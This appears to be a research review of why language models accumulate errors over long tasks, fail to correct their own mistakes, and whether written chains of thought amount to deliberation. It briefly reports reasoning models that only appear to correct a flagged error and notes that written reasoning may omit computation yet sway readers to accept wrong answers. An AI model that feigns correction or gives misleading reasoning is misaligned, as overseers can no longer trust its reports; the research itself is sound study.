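On a benchmark of short questions, moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a negligible gain, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. When errors are rare, the 50 per cent horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenth of the errors means ten times the length. Each doubling of the horizon takes half as much extra accuracy as the one before: from 99 to 99.5 per cent, then to 99.75. Steady exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete is therefore compatible with shrinking gains per step. (This horizon counts steps, unlike the time horizons of the evaluation group METR, which count human working time.)

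Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because it also assumes a constant error rate and no self-correction. They tested the first assumption and found that the error rate was not constant.

### The self-conditioning effect

If errors stay in the context and make further errors more likely, the error rate itself will rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple approximation. Let $\bar q$ be the error rate after a clean history, and let each expected earlier error add a fixed amount *c* to the probability of the next. The error rate at step *t* is then

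$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q$ = 0.01 and *c* = 0.02, the error rate grows to about 7 per cent by step 100 and 51 per cent by step 200. The formula is only a rough guide, because nobody fitted it to data and it becomes inaccurate as the probabilities approach one.

Errors cluster in practice. Rahman and colleagues used step-by-step human labels for agents working on software repositories and in computer terminals. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. But this doesn't prove that one error caused the next, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose one run in twenty is so hard that half its steps are wrong, and 1 per cent are wrong in the others. The ratio would then be about 16, even if no step affected the next.

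Isolating the effect of errors requires putting them into the context deliberately, as Sinha and colleagues did. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their values to a running total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39. The model only has to look up each value and add it to the total, without planning or recalling facts.

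In the main experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to give the total without writing out any intermediate steps. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models made hardly any errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty came from combining these operations while keeping track of a total.

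The researchers also tracked the accuracy of each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Even by this measure, accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

There were two possible explanations. The context was getting longer, and it was also filling up with wrong answers. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, of which a chosen share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, and the more errors there were, the lower it got. **This is the self-conditioning effect: a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, or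 what look like them.**

Increasing model size solved the problem of length but didn't remove the effect of past errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect has the same source as a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing whatever pattern its context contains, including a long list of wrong totals.

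Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to running totals. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten frontier and open-weight models on questions with wrong answers already in the context. The more wrong answers the context contained, the more likely the models were to repeat them, including on problems they could solve without that context. The effect appeared even when the researchers picked the wrong answers at random. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops sharply somewhere between 10 and 300 items, far short of the models' context limits. Its proposed explanation is that an error in one place affects accuracy everywhere else. But its equations let later errors affect earlier ones, which can't happen when a model writes from left to right.

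The evidence is rougher for agents in realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases where an agent kept building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, but they note that deciding which steps were wrong is often a matter of judgment.

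### Why reasoning models seemed immune

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 was now stable, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They conclude that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning.

The researchers discuss a confound. The software removed each chain of thought after its turn, so the context kept the model's earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. In the chains that the researchers inspected, the model also didn't refer back to its earlier totals. If it ignored its old answers, mistakes in them couldn't have led it to make more.

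The Qwen3 models' stability could come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for being right rather than for continuing a pattern, or from the absence of their earlier reasoning from the context. Two other results suggest the absence of that text matters. Ordinary models did much better when the researchers removed all but the most recent turns, and Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when their history included written steps with errors. But the Gemma test differed from the Qwen3 test in both respects, since the Gemma models had no reasoning training and their steps stayed in the context. A cleaner test would keep a trained reasoning model's reasoning in the context and add errors to it.

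The result also doesn't cover errors inside the chain of thought that a model is currently writing. The grid-world experiment showed that this text can strongly influence what the model does, at least if it has to answer straight away.

Separate evidence indicates that training can reduce a related problem. *DeLoop* (2026) studied loops, in which an agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same result. On average across six models, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one, though some of that gap probably reflects harder tasks. Training Qwen3-8B with the repeated actions as negative examples cut loops from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent. If conditioning on its own text made a model's repetition unavoidable, training couldn't have reduced it this much.

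Written reasoning also let models do far more within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in one response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. The scores of the reasoning models of 2025 are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Additions in one response |
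|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The horizon formula gives an accuracy of about 99.8 per cent per step for 120 steps and about 99.99 per cent for 2,176. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step can therefore produce an eighteenfold difference in length. A network can in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers also tried multiplying a series of small matrices, which is thought to need sequential steps. The pattern was similar, and without written steps the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

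### Carrying an error forward without making new ones

An error can make new errors more likely, as in the self-conditioning effect, or the model can carry one wrong value forward without making any new errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates different kinds of error by scoring each part of a task on its own.

Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, worked through a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to say so instead of processing the record. The model's answers stayed in its context.

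Of the three skills, only recognising repeated codes clearly became less accurate. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, though the data don't rule out a moderate rise. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2 per cent in the first 200 steps to 1.1 per cent in the last 200. Part of this rise came from codes that had last appeared a long time before, which couldn't happen early in the ledger. The rise also persisted when Serval looked only at steps with no earlier errors of any kind, so self-conditioning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although that check included few errors.

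The perfect count is consistent with the failing totals in the 2025 study, because adding one to the previous number is much easier than looking up a value and adding two-digit numbers. Counting may also just be continuing an obvious pattern. To test what the count depended on, Serval changed one of the model's own answers around step 100 so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Every later count was therefore wrong, but each step would have been correct by the measure Sinha and colleagues used, because it added 1 to the number before it.

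When each later message included a reminder of the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. But the experimenter supplied that number, and a working system would need a reliable source for it. Putting a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before every record made the count fail at some point in every run, but had no detectable effect on copying or adding.

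### Why deleting the error may not help

If past errors in the context cause new ones, one remedy is to remove them. This works fairly well for running totals, since the next step needs only the latest total. But an agent's mistakes may also have changed something outside its context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that earlier demonstrations of self-conditioning used histories that involved no external environment.

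Their main experiment used planning tasks in which an agent looks up options and enters its choices, such as a venue for one slot in a weekly schedule, in a grid. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. They left the wrong value in the grid, edited the history in different ways, and had another model, either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over. Then they measured how many of the next few unfinished slots it filled correctly.

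With the history unedited, the new model got 50 per cent of these slots right. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, the figure fell to 44 per cent. Adding a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a note of equal length with no useful content. The correct value was in the context in both the rewritten history and the truthful note, so merely seeing it can't account for the difference. One plausible reason is that the rewritten history made the slot look finished. (Self-delusion is a related mistake, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.)

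The comparison is limited because the note came from the user and the rewritten entry from the agent, and Pakhomov and colleagues acknowledge that models may simply attend more to users. Still, the experiment shows that a history with fewer visible errors can lead to worse results. A record helps an agent when it matches the state of the world, including the parts that are still wrong.

### Errors that begin in training

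The models discussed so far had mostly learned the right next step but sometimes got it wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that the way a model is trained may prevent it from learning that step.

During training with teacher forcing, a model always continues the correct text. A long-standing worry, known as exposure bias, is that the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan identify a different problem, which is that the correct tokens can reveal so much of the answer that the model never learns to plan it.

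The test is a path-finding task that looks almost trivial. Several arms lead from a starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Suppose the start is 7 and the two arms are 7–31–5–88 and 7–12–40–3. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, each with the point nearer the start first, and then gives 7 as the start and 88 as the goal. The model should write 7, 31, 5, 88. The easy method is to work backwards from 88, because only one connection leads to each point after the start.

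During training, the model learns to predict 5 with 7 and 31 already in its input, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 31. It can predict 88 the same way, and neither step requires using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

The only hard choice is between 31 and 12. Once the model has learned the trick, it can learn to search backwards from the goal only from this one token. It learns very little from it, because getting just one backward step wrong leaves the model at an arbitrary point, and its first move is then no better than a guess.

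The researchers trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 of these problems. The models learned the training examples perfectly. On new problems of the same shape, they did no better than picking an arm at random, getting about 50 per cent right with two arms and 20 per cent with five. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it was the wrong one.

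Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models learned to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, they could solve the task, so it wasn't too hard for the networks. The second change removed the giveaway by replacing the correct answer in the model's input with identical placeholder tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the map alone. This multi-token training was usually too difficult for the models to fit even the training examples. But it worked on some of the easier maps, where the models also solved new problems. They learned the later points on the path first, as one would expect if they were working backwards from the goal.

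LeCun's formula doesn't describe this kind of failure, because the error comes at the first choice and doesn't grow with length. The remedies also differ. If a model takes the right step 99 per cent of the time, a program that checks each step and backtracks can get a correct long answer from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no such program can make up for a model's failure to learn to plan is too strong for their own task. A program could let the model follow an arm, check whether it ends at the goal, and try again if it doesn't. With five arms, this would take five attempts on average. But if a problem had ten such choices in a row and the program could check only the final result, there would be nearly ten million combinations to try.

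Next-token training doesn't always prevent planning, since Claude plans its rhymes. Planning fails only when earlier parts of the answer depend on later ones and the later parts are easy to predict once the earlier ones are visible. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that this happens with stories, because the resolution is easy to predict once the model has seen the backstory that sets it up, but they haven't tested this.

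Ordinary next-token training can also work if the training text is arranged differently. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inserted points from later in the path, between special markers, just before the hard choice. The models trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples. With five points per arm, accuracy rose to 100 per cent for two, five and twenty arms, from 50, 20 and 5 per cent under standard training. The models could reach this accuracy without writing any of the inserted points themselves.

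On a graph with two arms of ten points each, models that wrote the path directly still did no better than chance. When Thankaraj and colleagues had a model write a later part of the path before the full path, its accuracy rose from 50 to 91 per cent.

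## Whether models find and correct their own mistakes

To correct an error, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and repair that step. Suppose a model writes that 5 × 16 = 96 and then prices an order at $116 when the right total is $100. It might notice that $116 is over the customer's stated budget without knowing which step is wrong. Or it might find the multiplication but write 96 again. Most experiments score only the final answer, so they don't measure these three abilities separately.

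It also matters whether the model finds the mistake by rereading its own working or learns of it from an outside source, such as a failing test or a customer's complaint.

### The negative findings of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, several groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* For general tasks, they found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself when prompted to review its answer without outside information. In some studies, reviewing an answer made it worse.

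They objected to the positive studies partly because some had used the correct labels. In these studies, a program compared each answer with the right one and asked for another attempt only if the answer was wrong, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under this rule, random guessing would eventually score 100 per cent on a question with four options. Other studies put the first attempt at an unfair disadvantage, by giving the model a poor prompt or by letting it use a search engine only when revising. They then credited self-correction with an improvement that a better first attempt might have achieved.

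Kamoi and colleagues found that correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or were fine-tuned on large amounts of data. They found that it also worked when an answer could be split into parts that are easy to check one by one, such as a list of names.

Finding errors seemed to be the main obstacle to correcting them. Gladys Tyen and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could often repair a mistake when told where it was, but struggled to identify the first wrong step in a chain of thought. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the same test to newer models. GPT-4 had located the first error in 17 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the task, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located it in 64 to 92 per cent. But reasoning training didn't guarantee an improvement.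 One 70-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse than GPT-4 on two of the five tasks.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to correct it, or may never have tried. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without correcting the error in the first condition and pointed out the mistake in the second.

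If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer in each condition, then

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the location of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model corrects only the user's errors. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on three sets of problems:

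| Problems | Error in the model's output | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| 1,313 school maths solutions with a planted error | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| 448 solutions with real errors by language models | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. Inserting the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent, and "But" and "However" reduced it by less. "Wait" contains no mathematics and leaves the weights unchanged, so in many of these cases the model could correct the error but did not start to.

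Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In several ordinary instruction-tuning datasets, the typical response contains no words like "wait" or "hmm". In two datasets of text by reasoning models, the median responses contain 30 and 170 of them. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning-model responses reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. The blind spot is measured as a ratio, and a little of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users. Most of it came from the model getting better at correcting itself, since its accuracy after an error in its own school maths solutions rose from 2 to 36 per cent.

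However, "Wait" is also a hint that the answer may be wrong. Every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so reconsidering could hardly do harm. In ordinary use, many first answers are right, and Jie Huang and colleagues had found that models asked to review their work often changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

### Moving the error out of the model's own text

Tsui also measured how the activations differed between the two conditions and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector at the last token of the error raised the Llama model's accuracy on school maths from 2 to 26 per cent, while a random vector had no effect. So the model's internal representation of who wrote the text affects whether it corrects the error. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

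Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models explicitly reject an error, as well as whether they get the right answer. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other runs they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in a memory block. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one of these forms of repetition made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but did so 87 per cent of the time when it was repeated in a memory block. In a check on another model, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning hardly helped.

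But the final answers did not change significantly. The models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong one, so the label mainly affected whether they reported the error. The samples were small, with 30 tasks per combination, and included only tasks where the model had failed to correct the error without an audit.

If models treat outside text more critically, having them review their work in a new session might help. Song (March 2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6 per cent, compared with 21.7 for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1,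 which was not significantly different from the score in a new session.

Song first reported that fresh sessions also had a clear advantage over a single review in the original session, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. The reviews were in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the original ones, which may have affected the scores. The result gives some support for starting a fresh session for a second review. It doesn't show that a fresh session beats a single review in the original one, and each found less than 30 per cent of the errors.

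A July 2026 paper offers a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat each token as a step that transforms the model's internal state, and multiply the derivatives of all the steps to see whether a small disturbance grows or fades. The spectral radius ρ of the product, its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms, measures this. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a marker such as "Wait" overcomes it if the marker's strength κ satisfies

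$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The theory allows a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but the right-hand side is then zero or negative, so any marker would work. The paper concedes that the threshold is vacuous in this case. It explains the effect of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, a value at which its own theorem allows no blind spot. The proof also derives that κ must lie below the threshold, then concludes the opposite. The theory assumes that each token's state is the previous token's state plus an update, whereas a transformer adds its updates from layer to layer at a single token. The blind spot still lacks a convincing formal explanation.

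### Reasoning models and planted errors

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's test. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right answer on 92 per cent of the school maths problems when the error was in its own output, and 89 per cent when it was in the user's message. Across all three sets, adding "Wait" raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, from 57 to 90 per cent, close to R1's 91 per cent. On this benchmark, reasoning models seem to do better mostly because they start checking without a cue.

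Models can also recover from an error planted partway through a chain of thought. Von Recum and colleagues took correct chains from nine reasoning models and altered them at one of five points, for example by adding a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times. In most settings, most of the continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Recovery often involved phrases such as "let me check". Accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased the chain in a way that kept its content but lost such expressions of doubt.

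The models could already solve all of these problems, and most of each chain was still the model's own correct work. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made recovery harder by starting the model's thinking with a whole unhelpful solution. One example puts a train of thought about photosynthesis in front of a question about polynomials. Most models could tell that such text was irrelevant when asked directly, but they often continued it when it appeared in their own thinking, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a lot with incorrect solutions, but models still did much worse than when they started from scratch.

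### Errors that models make themselves

A planted error may be easier for a model to correct than one it made itself. If a researcher inserts 3 + 4 = 6 into the model's reasoning, redoing the sum would still give 7, and the mismatch could expose the error. But if the model itself calculated 5 × 16 as 96, it may well get 96 again when it recalculates.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family recovered from planted arithmetic errors much more often than from their own. With a planted error, the models reasoned to a wrong result but then gave the right answer on 55 to 78 per cent of school maths problems. In one case the reasoning ended at $20 and the answer was $18. Without planted errors, this happened on less than 2 per cent of problems, but that figure includes problems where the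 reasoning was right. When reasoning without a planted error ended in a wrong result, the paper's figures imply that the answer was right 7 to 11 per cent of the time. Part of the remaining gap must reflect difficulty, since planted errors mostly fell on problems the models could solve and natural errors on those they found hard.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, using examples in which a planted error was followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They tried to make the planted errors match the ones models make naturally, and for multiplication their error generator could reproduce at least 95 per cent of the natural errors exactly. The models still learned mainly to spot planted errors. On Sudoku, a Qwen model recognised 94 per cent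 of planted errors but only 8 per cent of natural ones, which came from a twin model trained without planted errors.

On multiplication, the same Qwen model recognised 78 per cent of natural errors and repaired only 40 per cent. When it failed to repair an error, it wrote the same wrong result again a quarter of the time. A mistake's context seems to matter as well as its content, because a model makes natural errors where its own calculation leads to them.

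Tsui also tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on errors they had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The 64.5 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that models would correct most of their real mistakes if they took their own text for someone else's. The models may lack the knowledge to correct many of the errors they missed, in which case only outside information will help.

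### More checking or better checking

Reinforcement learning makes models check their work more often, but most of these checks don't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. Over 90 per cent of the rechecks confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and for most models under 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The rechecks used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

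This result is less negative than it seems. If a model's first answer is right 80 per cent of the time, rechecking can add at most 20 points, so a gain of 3.5 points would mean correcting about a sixth of its errors. The count also excludes mistakes that the model fixes before first stating an answer.

Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two ordinary models on chains of thought that stopped at either the first or the sixth statement of an answer. The longer chains, which contained more checks, improved accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and the models became hardly any better at correcting themselves afterwards.

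Reinforcement learning, or training on text from models that have had it, seems to remove most of the blind spot in the narrow sense Tsui measured. The evidence that such training helps models find their own natural errors is much weaker. That evidence comes mainly from open models of 2024 and 2025, and current flagship models may do better. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe could partly predict errors from a small reasoning model's activations, but that the signal could not be used to redirect the reasoning. Asking for another attempt lowered accuracy. According to *FoE* (2026), reasoning models sometimes refuse to correct an error, or only appear to correct it, even after being told it is there.

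Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to correct itself also depends on the model's starting ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then showed them problems they had failed along with their wrong solutions. The training had not taught them to correct themselves, presumably because they had rarely corrected themselves before it and so gave it too little to reinforce.

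## Whether writing and rereading steps amounts to deliberation

A reasoning model that starts a proof one way, runs into a difficulty and switches methods looks as if it has changed its mind for a reason. Experiments can measure what the model does, but whether it changed its mind for a reason also depends on what acting for a reason requires. Philosophers have long debated this, mostly without language models in mind.

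### What philosophers ask for

A deliberator starts with mutually exclusive options and must regard more than one of them as open. Philosophers disagree about how much openness this requires. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, some hold that deliberating commits us to believing in a free will that determinism would rule out. Others, including Daniel Dennett and Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, require only epistemic openness, which means roughly that the deliberator does not already know which option they will take. On this view, a person whose every choice follows from the laws of physics can still deliberate. Greedy decoding, which makes a model's output predictable from its prompt, would not prevent deliberation either.

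Considerations also have to determine which option is chosen, and they have to do so because of their content. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks this is enough for reasoning. His example is the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. The bird combines what it perceives with information it has stored, and what these states represent determines what it does.

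In *What is inference?* (2012), Paul Boghossian argues that inference requires more than a causal link between thoughts. In his example of inference, a person wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet. The conclusion comes quickly, but drawing it is still something the person does. He contrasts this with a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the man isn't inferring anything. Boghossian explains the difference with the Taking Condition, which says that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. McHugh and Way quote the condition from the 2014 print version of his paper in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016).

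Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, adds that inferring makes the premise the thinker's basis for the conclusion, so others can judge whether the belief rests on good reasons and hold the thinker responsible for it. Responsibility requires control, meaning the thinker could have reasoned differently if that had seemed better. He excludes machines because people don't hold a machine responsible for its reasoning, though they might blame its designers or users. But he bases this exclusion on his choice of which notion of inference matters for the theory of knowledge, not on a study of machines. He allows that transitions sensitive to content may be a good account of what machines do.

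### The regress

Suppose someone looking for their keys reasons that the keys are in the bag or the jacket ($P_1$) and not in the jacket ($P_2$), so they are in the bag ($C$). The Taking Condition requires a further thought, $T_1$, that the two premises support the conclusion. If $T_1$ is simply another premise, the condition applies again to the longer list:

$$T_1: P_1, P_2 \text{ support } C \qquad T_2: P_1, P_2, T_1 \text{ support } C \qquad T_3: P_1, P_2, T_1, T_2 \text{ support } C \quad \dots$$

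The thinker never gets to the bag. Lewis Carroll published this puzzle in 1895, and McHugh and Way use it to argue that $T_1$ can't be a premise. But if $T_1$ isn't a premise, it is hard to say what it does. They also doubt that children have the concept of one thing supporting another, though children certainly seem to reason.

Boghossian once thought the regress could not be answered, but now thinks he can answer it. In his example, a tennis player intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and that general intention guides each stroke without the player inferring anything from it. Taking the premises to support a conclusion could guide a thinker to that conclusion in the same way. In quick inferences the taking is tacit, much as people unlock their phones without rehearsing the rules they once learned.

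Wright (2012) draws the opposite lesson and would drop the condition. McHugh and Way would replace it with a weaker one, which requires a person who infers to treat the premises as if they supported the conclusion, but not to represent them as doing so. The tennis reply probably stops the regress. But a tacit state that guides behaviour without further inference is much like a disposition to treat premises as support, so the reply also brings Boghossian's view closer to those of his critics.

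The regress limits what a language model could achieve by writing more text. The model could write "this supports that" after every step, but it would still have to get from that sentence to the next one. At some point the model, like a person, has to take a step without writing a justification for it.

### Thinking out loud

A chain of thought resembles a person thinking out loud. Someone muttering through a long sum uses the spoken numbers to keep track, so the words are part of the method as well as a report of it. A model can use its written steps in the same way. The comparison gives less reason to think that those steps show all of the model's reasoning, because people who think out loud leave things out, and experiments with filler tokens show that a model can do a good deal of computation that never appears in its text.

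Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a vocabulary for this comparison that doesn't assume a model has a mind. He wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that record an AI system's beliefs, goals and suppositions over time, and he considers chains of thought a possible source for the record. Since beliefs in the ordinary sense may require a mind, he introduces "generalized" attitudes that don't. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. A log also needs to record more than which concepts are active. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

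Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, reject the comparison between a model's intermediate steps and human deliberation. They point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't require the steps to make sense to a reader. The steps may sound like human reasoning only because the training data contains so much of it. The researchers accept that the steps help the model and that some passages may have a readable meaning, but say readers can't rely on that meaning when judging an answer.

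One argument against treating written reasoning steps as deliberation concerns DeepSeek-R1's "aha moment". According to this argument, a person says "aha" when something changes in their mind, but a model has no such internal state, and its next forward pass differs from the last only by one more token in the context. This is unconvincing because one token can change the network's activations a great deal, and the model wrote "aha" because of activations it had already computed. The same reasoning would also imply that nothing changes inside a model when it writes down the result of a long calculation.

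Their worry about readers has better support. They describe an experiment by members of their group on people who couldn't check an answer themselves. These people saw the answer with or without the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Models trained on the wrong reasoning

The main evidence for this position comes from experiments by much the same group. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, wanted reasoning that a program could check line by line, so they trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included the working of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest estimated total cost:

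$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n), \qquad h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

*g* is the number of steps from the start to cell *n*, and *h* is the number of steps from *n* to the goal, ignoring walls. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the search begins with *g* = 0 and *h* = 1 + 2 = 3. The algorithm writes a line each time it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, and these lines form the trace. A program can replay a trace written by a model and find any illegal move.

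The researchers trained some models on correct traces, others on a "swapped" dataset that paired each maze and its correct path with the trace for a different maze, and a third group on only mazes and paths. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained model, on traces written in English. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved. "Corridors" are branching mazes without loops, "long corridors" have fewer branches, "caves" are open spaces carved by a random walk, and "scattered walls" have walls placed at random.

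| Model and training mazes | Training traces | Corridors | Long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, corridors | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Small, corridors | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small, corridors | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Small, scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Small, scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
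| Qwen3-8B, corridors | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, corridors | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, corridors | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

**The small models trained on traces for the wrong maze did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better.** The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. The result for mazes with scattered walls held up when Valmeekam and colleagues changed the random starting weights or the way they shuffled the traces. Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, which recovered once nearly all the traces were swapped. They conclude that traces help because they are consistent, regardless of their meaning.

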